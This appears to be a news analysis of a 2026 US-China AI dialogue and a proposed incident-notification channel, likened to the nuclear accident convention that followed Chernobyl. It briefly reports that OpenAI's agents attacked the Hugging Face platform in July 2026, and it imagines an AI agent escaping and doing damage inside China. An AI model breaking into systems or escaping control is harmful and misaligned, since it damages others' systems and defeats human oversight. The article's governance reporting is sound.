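The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, but Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states negotiated a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles an early version of that convention.

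The arrangement between the United States and China has two parts, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The governments couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

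Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out fuller aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer. In it, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" and didn't mention the military. Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that the United States would go on restricting advanced chips.

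The incident channel is less settled than the September announcement suggested. The Straits Times reported that after Shenzhen the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but its scope and operation remained unclear. Technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for alerting each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

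An AI accident leaves no fallout for a neighbour's instruments to detect. If a Chinese company's agent escaped and did its damage inside China, Washington might learn of it only if Beijing reported it, and the report could reveal how capable the agent was. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.
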